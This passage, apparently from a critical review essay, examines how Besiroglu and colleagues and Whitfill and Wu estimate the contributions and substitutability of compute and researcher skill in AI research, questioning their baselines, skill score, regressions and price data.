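$$P = \frac{A}{1+A} \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{P}{1-P}$$

For image classification, *A* is the number of right answers for each wrong one. A model with 75% accuracy gets three right for each one wrong, so *A* is 3. At 80% accuracy, *A* is 4. Technology has therefore risen by a third, and the progress score is the natural logarithm of 4/3, which is 0.288. This equals the sum of the two logarithms in their progress measure:

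$$\log\frac{0.80}{0.75} + \log\frac{0.25}{0.20} = 0.065 + 0.223 = 0.288$$

The fall in error, from 25% to 20%, supplies more than three quarters of the score, and its share grows as accuracy approaches 100%.

Besiroglu and colleagues chose this curve because it fits the idea that a new problem is hardest at the start, when nothing works, and at the end, when only the most difficult cases remain. It also implies that error falls as a power of compute, as scaling-law studies have found. Their appendix derives the exponent of this power law as β, but in their notation it should be β/(1 − θ). Error still follows a power law after this correction, and the mistake does not affect their data or regressions.

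The choice of curve still matters because *A* can't be observed directly. Erdil and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether a measure of efficiency, its logarithm or its exponential should represent technology. They advise picking the version that would eventually grow exponentially if research inputs did. The ratio of right to wrong answers could grow this way, but raw accuracy can't because it never exceeds 100%.

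The interpretation is looser for object detection, where a program has to locate objects as well as name them. The usual score, box average precision, depends partly on how well the program's boxes overlap with boxes drawn by people, measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box average precision of 50% does not mean one right answer for each wrong one. In Thompson's 2020 survey, the best systems scored 53.3% on MS COCO and 88.4% on ImageNet. From those scores, one more percentage point counts as 0.04 of progress on MS COCO and 0.10 on ImageNet.

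### The effect of the baseline

Besiroglu and colleagues set the starting figure at the median accuracy of the earlier models that researchers were using for comparison at the time. This follows normal practice in machine learning, where researchers report how far they improve on established models. The equations label the starting figure by date but not by individual paper, so papers from the same period on the same benchmark appear to share the same figure.

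If they do, one might expect a poorly chosen baseline to do little harm, because it would raise or lower every score in the year and the year effect would absorb the change. It doesn't work out that way, because the regression uses the logarithm of progress. Two invented papers show what happens:

| Accuracy of the new model | Progress from a 75% baseline | Progress from a 70% baseline |
|---|---|---|
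| 78% | 0.167 | 0.418 |
| 80% | 0.288 | 0.539 |
| Ratio of the two scores | 1.72 | 1.29 |

With the 75% baseline, the better paper made 72% more progress, but with the 70% baseline it made only 29% more. If the two teams differed only in compute, the higher baseline would more than double the estimated elasticity of compute, and the same would hold for skill if they differed only in skill. The ratio between the two elasticities should therefore be more reliable than either alone. Besiroglu and colleagues don't report how their estimates change with other baselines.

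The logarithm also gives very small improvements a lot of influence. An improvement from 75% to 80% enters the regression as log(0.288), or −1.2, and one from 75% to 85% as −0.5. An improvement from 75% to 75.1% enters as −5.2, far from the other two, although the three models might differ mainly in luck. If a model only matches its baseline or falls short of it, its progress is zero or negative and has no logarithm. The paper doesn't describe how it treats such models. If they were dropped, the regressions exclude some of the least successful projects, which adds to the publication bias.

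Baselines also differ in age. The idea production function describes progress over a fixed period, but an improvement over a three-year-old model also reflects three years of other people's ideas. Year effects correct for this difference only if all papers from a given year share a baseline.

### How the skill score works

Economists often judge scientists by their citations or by the h-index, which is 10 for someone who has 10 papers with at least 10 citations each. Besiroglu and colleagues wanted a better measure for machine learning, a young field in which junior researchers do much of the work. Citations take years to accumulate, so a talented student scores low on both measures.

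The dataset began with 115,235 papers by 223,703 authors, all posted on arXiv between 1993 and 2021 in five categories related to machine learning. Comparing names and titles matched 90.1% of the authors to Scopus, a database of publications and citations. In a check of 300 random matches, 96% were correct. Most of the errors are probably harmless, but a wrong match can give a beginner the record of a famous professor with the same name.

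The team described each paper's authors with a list of 269 numbers. The list covers the h-index, publications and citations of up to 20 authors over four years, and the rankings of their institutions. If a paper has more than 20 authors, the list covers the first 15 and the last 5, since senior researchers often come last. It also includes the publication date, the number of authors, the grants their institutions received over five years, and how many authors work for universities, governments and companies.

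Besiroglu and colleagues used 49,251 publications to train the neural network to predict citations and prestige from these numbers. The prestige rating, called SJR, gives more weight to citations from influential journals. The team trained the network in several rounds because almost 45,000 papers had first-year citation counts, but only about 13,000 also had prestige ratings.

The important part of the design is a single unit that follows many large layers. All the network's information about the authors must pass through this bottleneck as one number, the skill score. The network then adds the publication date and predicts each outcome separately.

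The team removed the papers with vision models from the training data before scoring them, so a paper's own citations could not influence its score. The inputs describe the authors as they were at the time of publication, so their later fame doesn't affect the score either. These precautions rule out the most obvious circularity, in which a paper's success makes its authors look skilled.

The score measures human capital, but it doesn't separate the quality of researchers from their number. A larger team can score higher because it has more good people or because papers with many authors tend to attract more citations. Besiroglu and colleagues intend the score to measure a team's total research input, adjusted for quality. A manager therefore couldn't use the score's elasticity to decide between hiring one excellent researcher and hiring three average ones.

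### How well the score predicts citations and prestige

Besiroglu and colleagues tested the score on 4,081 papers held out of training. The score accounted for more than 55% of the variation in each outcome, roughly four to five times as much as the authors' previous publications, previous citations or h-index did. The prestige sample was smaller, at 1,312 papers.

Besiroglu and colleagues recognise that it is somewhat unfair to compare a network that has 269 inputs with a single number such as the h-index, so they gave the same inputs to a lasso regression, a linear method that discards weak predictors. The network's average squared error was at least 40% lower than the lasso's for every outcome, so its advantage came partly from combining the inputs more flexibly.

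The score also did well on the 1,230 test papers whose authors all had two or fewer previous publications. Most of the usual measures predicted little or nothing for these papers, because the authors had almost no record to measure. The score must have relied largely on other inputs, such as the institution and the size of the team. Those inputs help predict citations, but they make the score a less direct measure of the researchers' own ability.

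The tests show that the score predicts attention and prestige, which are not the same as skill. Besiroglu and colleagues say it is unclear how citations and journal quality relate to scientific merit, novelty or insight. A paper may attract citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are well known. The network's training data also included machine learning papers of every kind, including theory and language processing. People who write highly cited theory may not be the best at training an accurate image classifier.

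If these differences are random, they probably lower the estimated elasticity of skill and shift some of skill's effect to the estimate for compute, as errors in headcounts did in the invented field. Besiroglu and colleagues discuss this kind of error for compute but not for skill, where it is probably larger.

### The score's arbitrary zero

Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the skill score has no natural unit, but their design solves part of this problem. Each prediction has to be a linear function of the score, so squaring every score would change the predictions. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the predictions unchanged, and it would also leave the elasticity unchanged because the percentage differences between scores would stay the same.

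Adding a constant to every score is a bigger problem. The network could add 1 to each score and subtract the effect at the next step without changing its predictions. Two teams with scores of 1 and 2, a difference of 100%, would then have scores of 2 and 3, a difference of 50%. For the same difference in the teams' results, the estimated elasticity of skill would be about 1.7 times as large. We can't determine from the prediction task which version is right. Besiroglu and colleagues don't discuss this problem, which affects skill but not compute, because zero FLOP has a clear meaning.

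### Skill or access to resources?

Another problem that Besiroglu and colleagues do not examine is that some inputs to the score may carry information about compute. Highly ranked institutions and those with large grants can usually afford more hardware, and a company affiliation may indicate access to a large computing cluster. If well-equipped teams write papers that attract more citations, the network will probably use this information. An author's citation record may also partly reflect years of working with good equipment.

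The regressions control for the compute in each paper's final run, but not in the trial runs. A company team that tries 100 designs before its final run will probably get a better result than an equally talented university team that can afford to try only five, even if their final runs are the same size. If the company team's affiliation gives it a higher skill score, the regression will attribute the benefit of the extra experiments to skill.

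Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem in national statistics, where the amount of growth that economists attribute to human capital affects how much they attribute to technology. In the vision data, the score may reflect experimental compute, engineering support or private datasets as well as skill. This would make the elasticity of skill too high, whereas random error in the score would make it too low. The published tests cannot show which effect is larger.

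Besiroglu and colleagues assume that knowledge is shared across the field, because researchers commonly publish their papers, code and software tools. If some highly skilled groups keep useful methods secret, the model will count that knowledge as part of those groups' human capital. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, this would make their estimate of compute's share too low.

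One could test how much the skill score depends on resources by retraining the network without grants, institutional rankings and types of employer. If the estimated elasticity of skill then fell sharply, part of the original estimate probably came from resources, although the new score would also lose some real information about junior researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues do not report this test, but they do check whether their results hold when they remove a few papers or use longer or shorter time periods.

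## What the paper-level data show for compute and for researchers

With a progress score, a compute estimate and a skill score for each paper, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate both elasticities in a single regression:

$$\log g_i = \phi_t + \gamma \log S_i + \beta \log C_i + \alpha_1 X_i + \alpha_2 R_i + u_i$$

Here $g_i$ is a paper's progress over its baseline, $S_i$ is the skill score of its authors and $C_i$ is the training compute of its best model. $X_i$ is 1 if the model learned from extra data, and $R_i$ is 1 if the paper is a new implementation of earlier work. Both are otherwise 0. The last term, $u_i$, covers everything else, including luck.

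The year effect $\phi_t$ absorbs the existing stock of knowledge and anything else that papers from year *t* share, such as better software. The estimate of β therefore depends on whether, for example, a 2018 team with ten times the compute typical of that year also made more progress than was typical.

Without year effects, the regression would attribute to compute the gains that came from what the whole field had learned. The compute behind the largest image classifiers in the data doubled about every 8.7 months, so it rose about 17-fold in three years while methods also improved. But year effects also absorb the influence of past discoveries on new ones, so the regression gives no estimate of θ.

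### The estimated elasticities

The table gives the estimates with standard errors in brackets. The pooled rows combine the two tasks.

| Task | Models | Compute, β | Skill, γ | Trend per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.111 (0.021) | 0.246 (0.086) | none |
| Image classification, with trend | 96 | 0.140 (0.029) | 0.350 (0.085) | 0.051 (0.014) |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.246 (0.106) | 0.352 (0.165) | none |
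| Object detection, with trend | 40 | 0.253 (0.090) | 0.319 (0.158) | 0.013 (0.030) |
| Pooled | 136 | 0.145 (0.022) | 0.278 (0.088) | none |
| Pooled, with trend | 136 | 0.176 (0.017) | 0.298 (0.076) | 0.032 (0.004) |

In the pooled estimates, doubling compute is associated with about 11% more progress (2^0.145 ≈ 1.106), and doubling the skill score with about 21% more. The 95% intervals are roughly 7% to 14% for compute and 8% to 37% for skill, so the compute estimate is much more precise.

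These percentages apply to the improvement over the baseline, so the effect on accuracy is quite small. Suppose a team raised accuracy from 75% to 80%. With twice the compute it would have reached about 80.5%, and with twice the skill score about 81%.

The effect of compute is also smaller here than in simpler comparisons. The estimate for image classification implies that ten times the compute would cut this team's error rate from 20% to 18.7%, a fall of about 6%. In their 2020 survey, Thompson and colleagues found a fall of 15% or 22% for the same increase, depending on the measure of compute. Their main comparison covered papers from different years and related compute to the whole error rate, while the elasticity here applies only to the gain over a baseline. The predicted fall would be larger for a team that had improved more on its baseline.

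The estimate for skill is higher than the estimate for compute in every row. If we treat the errors in the two estimates as independent, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level only for image classification with a trend. Compute's elasticity is more than twice as high in object detection as in image classification, but that difference isn't significant because the 40 object detection models give imprecise estimates.

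The versions with a trend are harder to interpret. A full set of year effects absorbs all differences between years, so a trend could only pick up differences between papers from early and late in the same year. For image classification, an estimate based on those differences alone should have a standard error of about 0.13. The reported standard error is 0.014, which is what we would expect from a trend fitted across the whole period. These versions therefore probably rely partly on comparisons between papers from different years, which brings back the collinearity between compute and time.

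Taken literally, the positive trend also means that later teams made more progress with the same inputs. Besiroglu's dissertation, however, found that research productivity fell across the field as a whole. The baselines could explain the conflict. If later researchers compared their models with older or weaker ones, progress scores would have risen even if research had become no more productive.

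### How well each input predicts progress

How well an input predicts progress depends on how much it varies as well as on its elasticity, so skill's higher elasticity does not make it the better predictor. Compute spans about four orders of magnitude in image classification, so its elasticity of 0.111 implies a 2.8-fold difference in progress between the models with the least and the most compute. The highest skill score would have to be about 64 times the lowest to produce the same difference.

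Besiroglu and colleagues plot skill in standard deviations from the mean, but they don't give the mean or the standard deviation in the score's own units, so we can't convert the plot into percentage differences. Even if we could, the percentages would depend on the score's arbitrary zero. The tables also give no R² for the main regressions, so we can't calculate how much of the variation in progress compute and skill each account for.

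The reported log-likelihoods, which measure how well each equation fits, allow a rough estimate of how much progress the equations leave unexplained. A typical image classification paper's progress differed from the prediction by a factor of about 1.5, in either direction. In object detection the factor was about 2. An image classification team that fell short by a factor of 1.5, through bad luck or a weak idea, would need about 37 times the compute to make up the difference.

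If compute is evenly spread over its range on a logarithmic scale, it accounts for at most about a third of the variation in progress in image classification. The true share is probably lower, because this calculation ignores variation from skill and year effects.

An appendix reports R² for a different outcome, the error rate itself. These analyses use one input at a time and no year effects, and they separate ImageNet models trained with extra data from those trained without it.

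| R² with the error rate | Compute | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, lower of the two groups | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Image classification, higher of the two groups | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Object detection | 0.38 | 0.13 |

In object detection, compute clearly predicts error better than skill does. In image classification, it predicts error better than skill or about equally well. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the association with skill as generally much weaker. But the comparison favours compute because both compute and accuracy rose over time. Predicting error also differs from predicting progress, since a team can reach a low error rate by making a small improvement on an excellent earlier model.

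These figures also show that compute and skill are correlated. If two inputs are uncorrelated, their separate R² values cannot add up to more than 1. In one group of image classifiers, skill has an R² of 0.57 and compute has at least 0.53, for a total of at least 1.10. If both values come from straight-line fits to the same models, teams in that group with higher skill scores must have tended to use more compute. Some of this correlation could arise because both inputs grew over time, and adding year effects to the regression would remove that part.

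### How much of a research budget should go to compute

As in the invented field, a company that minimizes its costs would spend on compute and staff in proportion to their elasticities:

$$\text{compute's share of spending} = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

The pooled estimates give compute a budget share of 0.145/(0.145 + 0.278), or 34%. With a budget of $1 million, the company would spend about $343,000 on compute and $657,000 on staff. Another 1% of compute would cost $3,430 and add 0.145% to progress, while another 1% of staff would cost $6,570 and add 0.278%. Either way, each extra $1,000 would add about 0.042%. If the company spent only $100,000 on compute, the next $1,000 would add nearly five times as much progress if it went to compute instead of staff.

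Besiroglu and colleagues start from elasticities and calculate what share of spending should go to compute. Across the six versions of their regression, that share ranges from 29% to 44%. Douglas and Verstyuk did the reverse, taking their exponent of 0.20 from the research industry's spending.

They compare this with a US National Science Foundation survey of university research spending in 2020. Equipment and software made up about 6% of spending in science and engineering overall, so vision research looks roughly five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering in general. The share was 7% to 11% in the branches of engineering, 14% in chemistry and 15% in physics. They also cite a study of Belgian companies in which capital's share of research was below 15%.

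The comparison is imperfect because the survey records what universities spent, whereas the vision figure is what an ideal company would spend. If universities buy too little equipment in every field, part of the gap comes from their budgeting rather than from deep learning. Comparing the 34% with what the teams in the dataset spent would be a better test, but the study has no data on their budgets.

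The estimates also carry considerable statistical uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues find that all six shares are significantly above 15%. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 50% for the pooled share and about 11% to 71% for object detection. The estimated share is about ten percentage points higher for object detection than for image classification, but the difference is not statistically significant.

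The formula assumes that the market for research is competitive and that teams can buy as much of each input as they want at a fixed price. These assumptions often don't hold at universities, where a department may get free time on a shared computing cluster or have a grant that it can spend only on salaries. Doctoral students may also accept low pay in return for training, so their wages can be a poor measure of how much they contribute.

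For γ to describe a wage bill, this dataset also requires the assumption that a team with twice the skill score costs twice as much. Nobody has shown that it does, and the answer depends on where the score's zero lies. In the previous section's example, moving the zero changed the elasticity of skill by a factor of about 1.7. A change of that size in the pooled estimate would move compute's share to 23% or 47%, depending on the direction. The exact share therefore means little, but the qualitative conclusion would still hold, because even 23% is above the figures for other sciences.

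Besiroglu and colleagues also use these shares to project economic growth. If all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, their model predicts long-run productivity growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year, compared with an average of 1.2% from 1948 to 2021. They take compute's share from the vision data but set γ at 0.4, based on older studies of innovation. With the pooled estimates of both β and γ and no other changes, their formula gives 1.2% to 1.5%. The projected doubling of growth therefore depends on assuming that research labour is more productive than it appears in their own data.

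### Tests of robustness

Besiroglu and colleagues checked whether the results depend on a few unusual papers. For object detection, they repeated the regression for all 9,880 ways of leaving out 3 of the 40 models. For image classification and the pooled data, they left out 5 models at random, a million times each. Most of the estimates stayed close to their usual values.

This is a good test for object detection because it covers every possible set of three papers. For image classification, a million trials cover only 1.6% of the possible sets of five. They would almost certainly reveal one or two very influential papers but could easily miss a particular combination of five. The test also can't detect a bias that affects all the papers, such as selective publication.

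Another check varies the length of the periods used to group papers. With shorter periods, papers in each group draw on nearly the same stock of knowledge, but each group has fewer papers. The table gives the elasticities of compute and skill for three period lengths, without a trend, and the compute share they imply.

| Period | Image classification | Object detection | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
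| 6 months | 0.099 and 0.250 (28%) | 0.215 and 0.400 (35%) | 0.150 and 0.294 (34%) |
| 12 months | 0.111 and 0.246 (31%) | 0.246 and 0.352 (41%) | 0.132 and 0.245 (35%) |
| 18 months | 0.155 and 0.332 (32%) | 0.214 and 0.348 (38%) | 0.142 and 0.218 (39%) |

The estimates vary by much less than their uncertainty. Compute's share is between 28% and 41% without a trend, and including one raises it to 46%.

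The pooled 12-month figures should match the main results, but they don't. The elasticities here are 0.132 for compute and 0.245 for skill, compared with 0.145 and 0.278 in the main table. With a trend included, they are 0.142 and 0.263 here and 0.176 and 0.298 there. Besiroglu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. It is minor in practice, since doubling compute goes with 10% more progress instead of 11%, and doubling skill with 19% instead of 21%.

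The log-likelihoods suggest that the two sets of pooled estimates come from different data or different equations. A pooled regression forces both tasks to have the same elasticities, so it can't fit the same data better than two separate regressions. The separate regressions have a combined log-likelihood of −92.1, where higher is better. The main pooled regression fits worse, at −106.6, but the pooled regression in the robustness check fits better, at −87.3, which would be impossible if everything else were the same.

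Besiroglu and colleagues write that a likelihood ratio test, which compares model fit, favours the pooled regression over the separate ones. On the figures in their main tables, however, the test would favour the separate regressions. If the tasks have different elasticities, the pooled estimate they prefer, 0.145, is an average of two different effects and may describe neither task well. These figures come from the 2023 preprint, and the later journal version may differ.

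### Whether compute can replace skill

The main regression assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Besiroglu and colleagues test this assumption by adding a term:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\gamma\beta\,(\log S_i-\log C_i)^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The term is zero when σ is 1. If compute and skill are complements, ρ is negative, and a team with a lot of one and little of the other does worse than the main equation predicts. If they are substitutes, such a team does better than predicted.

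The estimates of σ are very close to 1 in all six versions, within a plotted range of 0.90 to 1.10, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that their assumption is reasonable. They add that if researchers were harder to replace than they assume, compute's share of an ideal budget would be lower than they estimate.

The precision of these estimates is hard to believe. σ can be estimated only from the curvature in the relationship between inputs and progress, and individual papers scatter widely around any curve. With 96 image classifiers, compute spread evenly over four orders of magnitude, and the scatter in these data, a 95% interval for σ should run from about 0.75 to 1.5 at best.

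One possible cause is the choice of units. The extra term is an approximation that works well only when the skill score and compute are numerically close. Training compute in these papers is around 10²⁰ FLOP, and the skill score is presumably far smaller. Unless the researchers rescaled the inputs first, the approximation could produce values near 1 whatever the true elasticity is.

Whether σ is 0.75 or 1.5 matters for forecasts. Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, as in the first section's example, and the number of researchers rises 1,000-fold while compute stays fixed. Output rises about 6-fold if σ is 0.75 and 166-fold if σ is 1.5. The vision data also cover a narrower kind of substitution, between one team's skill and the size of its final training run. Replacing researchers with chips across a company's whole research programme may be easier or harder, and measuring this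 directly requires company data.

### Would more compute have caused better results?

We can treat 0.145 as the marginal contribution of compute only if we assume that teams with more compute were otherwise similar to their contemporaries, apart from their skill scores and the two yes-or-no markers. Besiroglu and colleagues write that they "suppose that this variation is due to inputs", but there are good reasons to doubt it.

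The most obvious source of bias is that strong teams may obtain more compute. Year effects don't correct for this, because they don't remove differences between teams in the same year. The skill score should help, but it measures skill imperfectly. Suppose the part of skill that the score misses is 0.2% higher for every 1% more compute, and has the same elasticity as measured skill, 0.278. The estimated elasticity of compute would then be too high by 0.2 × 0.278, or about 0.056, and the true elasticity would be about 0.09 instead of 0.145.

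With only 136 models, there are probably too few from most laboratories to compare each laboratory with itself over time.

The estimate could also be inflated because teams usually try a design in small runs before they commit to a large one. If the small runs go well, they have a reason to use more compute in the final run, and if the runs go badly, they may stop early or publish a small model. Good ideas would then get more compute even among equally skilled teams with equal budgets.

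Random errors in the compute figures and selective publication probably push the estimate down. Since the biases work in opposite directions and nobody has measured them, we can't say whether 0.145 is too high or too low.

Even if the elasticity β is free of bias, most or all of it could reflect the direct effect of model size, because the compute figure covers only the final training run. When a team makes an old design bigger and its accuracy rises, the progress score counts the gain as technical progress even though nobody has had a new idea.

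This is a serious problem for predicting how quickly algorithms will improve. If all of β comes from the size of the final model, the estimate does not show whether extra experimental compute leads to better methods. Compute's 34% share would then describe the best budget for reaching high accuracy rather than for discovering better methods. The marker for new implementations of earlier work does not solve this, because original designs also perform better when they are larger.

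The skill estimate has the opposite weakness, because some of the apparent effect of skill may come from experimental compute (see the previous section). If both problems are large, the compute estimate reflects the direct effect of large models, and the skill estimate includes much of the benefit of experiments.

The effect on one team may also differ from the effect on the field, as it could in a randomised trial. If two teams discover the same training trick, both get higher progress scores, although the field gains only one trick. The year effects also absorb any benefit the trick brings to later papers. Doubling every team's compute could therefore speed up the field by more or less than 11%.

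### Do the results apply outside computer vision?

Besiroglu and colleagues chose vision because it has objective scores and because enough papers report their compute. They argue that the results probably apply to other uses of deep learning, since almost all modern systems have many layers and learn by repeatedly adjusting the network to reduce its errors. Their sample covers several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. They also cite cases in which methods that raised ImageNet scores later helped with language, audio and games.

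A 2020 study by Tom Henighan and colleagues found that the best size for a transformer depends on the compute budget in nearly the same way for images, text, video and mathematics. This suggests that the effect of compute depends more on the type of network than on the task.

The argument from similar scaling is fairly persuasive for compute but provides almost no evidence about skill. A transformer may scale the same way on pictures and text, but good researchers could still matter more in one field than in the other. Compute's share depends on both elasticities, so similar scaling alone doesn't show that the share carries over. Even the compute estimates for the two vision tasks differ by a factor of two, though this may be chance.

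Data could also limit the results. Computer vision has large collections of labelled images, while in a field such as protein research each example can require expensive laboratory work. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that if compute and data are complements, extra compute will achieve less where data are scarce, but they reply that people will invest in collecting or simulating data when a problem is economically important. They also argue that compute can partly make up for missing data, citing 2022 work on language models by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, whose equation adds separate terms for model size and data.

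That equation supports only the weaker conclusion that compute can substitute for data up to a point. Its terms are separate, so making a model larger reduces the error from its small size but not the error from too little data. The argument about investment is better, although collecting data also takes labour and money, which would change how a research budget should be divided.

Most forecasters care mainly about large language models, which differ from these vision models in several ways. The largest image classifiers in the sample used around 10²² FLOP, far less than leading language models use today, so applying the elasticities to language models means extrapolating well beyond the data. The skill score uses the individual records of at most 20 authors, while hundreds of people may work on one language model. Companies now keep many methods secret, which weakens the assumption that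 everyone working in the same year has the same knowledge.

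## What AI companies' mix of compute and staff reveals

The vision papers gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) close to 1, but for single teams rather than whole companies. A company divides money between chips and people across its whole research programme, and it can change the split as prices change. Whitfill and Wu used these choices to estimate σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method doesn't require measuring research output, so it avoids the problems with benchmarks and baselines, but it assumes that companies know what compute and staff are worth to them.

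### How prices reveal substitutability

A company that does a fixed amount of research as cheaply as possible gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on compute as from the last dollar it spends on staff. If the price of chips halves, a dollar buys twice as much compute, so the company buys more. Each extra chip per employee is less useful than the one before, so the company stops adding chips when the last dollar spent on compute is again as productive as the last dollar spent on staff.

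How far the company goes depends on how quickly extra compute loses its value. If a computer can test hundreds of designs in place of a researcher who would have picked the best three, the value falls slowly and the company buys many more chips. If a person must plan and interpret every experiment, extra chips soon sit idle. In a CES model, this gives

$$\ln\frac{C}{S} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r}$$

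where *C* is research compute, *S* is staff, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line. The table shows what happens when compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff.

| σ | Compute per employee | Spending on compute relative to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | rises 380-fold | rises 38-fold |
| 1 | rises 10-fold | stays the same |
| 0.5 | rises 3.2-fold | falls by 68% |
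| 0 | stays the same | falls by 90% |

As compute gets cheaper relative to labour, compute per employee rises whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above zero, so a rise alone doesn't show that the inputs are substitutes. A rise in compute's share of the budget as its price falls indicates that they are.

### Two opposite answers

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58, which would make compute and staff strong substitutes. They gave each company its own constant, so the estimate depends on changes within companies over time.

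Their other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant. The constant allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. The equation becomes

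$$\ln\frac{C}{S} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln T$$

where *T* is training compute. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, which is effectively zero. At zero, more staff would add nothing without more experiments.

The answer reverses because a unit of compute got cheaper while an experiment got more expensive. Suppose that a FLOP becomes 100 times cheaper while the largest training runs become 10,000 times bigger. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much as before. If compute's share of spending rises over the same period, this implies that compute and researchers are substitutes when compute is priced per FLOP, but complements when it is priced per experiment.

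A more basic problem is also that Whitfill and Wu always set research compute at one third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same throughout their data. We therefore can't learn from these data how companies trade experiments against staff. Whitfill and Wu come close to this point in a footnote, warning that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" because it treats the number of experiments as constant.

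The one-third rule also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The outcome is the logarithm of training compute per employee, minus a constant, and the added control is the logarithm of training compute. At a given level of training compute, the outcome varies only with headcount, so the −0.10 means that headcount had almost no relationship with relative prices. The R² of 0.98 is unsurprising, because the regression uses training compute to predict a ratio that contains it, and training compute varied much more than headcount.

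The first estimate has a similar weakness. It measures how fast training compute per employee rose as chips became cheaper relative to staff. A company that trains a bigger model because bigger models perform better will appear to be replacing researchers with compute, even if it does research as before.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, they argue, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ. That would be a reasonable test if they had separate data on research compute. But with the one-third rule, the estimate would probably change whichever version was right.

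### The data behind the estimates

Whitfill and Wu list 25 company-years of data across the four companies, but their main regressions use 27, and the paper does not explain the difference. DeepMind supplies 11 company-years. DeepSeek's data start only in 2023, so they have very little influence on an estimate based on changes over time.

Each variable involves some guesswork:

| Variable | Source | Main weakness |
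|---|---|---|
| Staff | A commercial database of company headcounts | Includes sales, product and operations staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a company released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 |
| Wages | Company accounts where available | Accounts cover only about half of the company-years |
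| Price of compute | Rental rates for graphics chips | Requires guesses about which chips each company used |

The accounts cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu estimated wages from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay.

As with the trial runs behind the vision papers, an error in the ratio of research to training compute changes the estimate only if it grows or shrinks proportionally over time. The estimate would be the same if OpenAI had always used nine times as much compute for research as for final training, instead of one third as much. But if the true ratio fell tenfold while compute became 100 times cheaper relative to staff, the first estimate should be about 2.1.

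Hiring could instead make the estimate of 2.58 too low. If companies hired sales and product staff especially quickly after chatbots became popular, research staff grew more slowly than total staff, and compute per researcher would have risen faster than the data show.

Whitfill and Wu repeated their estimates with different samples and methods. The standard errors in brackets allow for errors in the data, except in the last row.

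| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The raw-compute results are less consistent than the paper suggests when it describes the results as qualitatively similar in all cases. The raw-compute estimate for 2020 onwards is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and the one that uses a different price of compute is below 1.

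For the last row, Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for reverse causation by using an instrument, a variable that changes an input's price without directly affecting the company's research methods. Their instrument was the general wage for skilled workers near each company. This helps if wages are the source of the bias, but most of the change in relative prices came from chips. Local wages also tend to rise over time, as does almost everything else in the data, and AI companies may push them up by hiring. The instrument therefore does little to separate the effect of prices from shared trends.

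### Criticisms and replies

When the paper first appeared online, a critic pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a new method trains the same model with half the FLOP, the effective price of compute halves even if the rental price stays the same. Whitfill and Wu accepted the point. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months and got the estimate of 0.89.

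That correction seems to have been incomplete. In an invented example, compute becomes 1.7 times cheaper relative to staff each year and compute per employee rises 4-fold. This gives a σ of ln 4/ln 1.7, or 2.6, close to the main estimate. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold a year, so effective compute becomes 4.8 times cheaper relative to staff. Dividing ln 4 by ln 4.8 gives 0.88, close to the corrected estimate. But better algorithms also increase the effective compute per employee, which rises 11-fold a year instead of 4-fold. With both corrections, σ is about 1.5, so the inputs would still be substitutes, though less strongly than in the main estimate.

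Another criticism was of the assumption that companies minimize their costs, and so spend on staff and compute in proportion to the elasticity of research output with respect to each. The critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and that doubling its research compute would multiply it by 1.18. These guesses imply that the elasticity for staff is about 2.5 times that for compute. But the critic also guessed that Anthropic spent only 0.28 times as much on researchers as on research compute, about a ninth of the ratio the assumption implies.

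In reply, Whitfill and Wu cited a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, a ratio of 0.7. Using this ratio with the critic's guess about returns shrinks the gap to a factor of 3.5. That estimate combines data from two companies, and nobody had measured the returns, so the gap may not exist. If it does, either the companies spend too little on staff or the listed prices leave out important costs.

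Companies may face hidden costs. A company that doubles its staff in a year has to train the newcomers and find people to manage them, so an extra researcher costs more than their salary. A company may get chips at a discount through a partnership, or buy them early because it expects to need them later. Whitfill and Wu agreed that such costs could bias their estimate, especially because the costs change over time. They suggested that including the previous year's headcount might partly correct for slow hiring.

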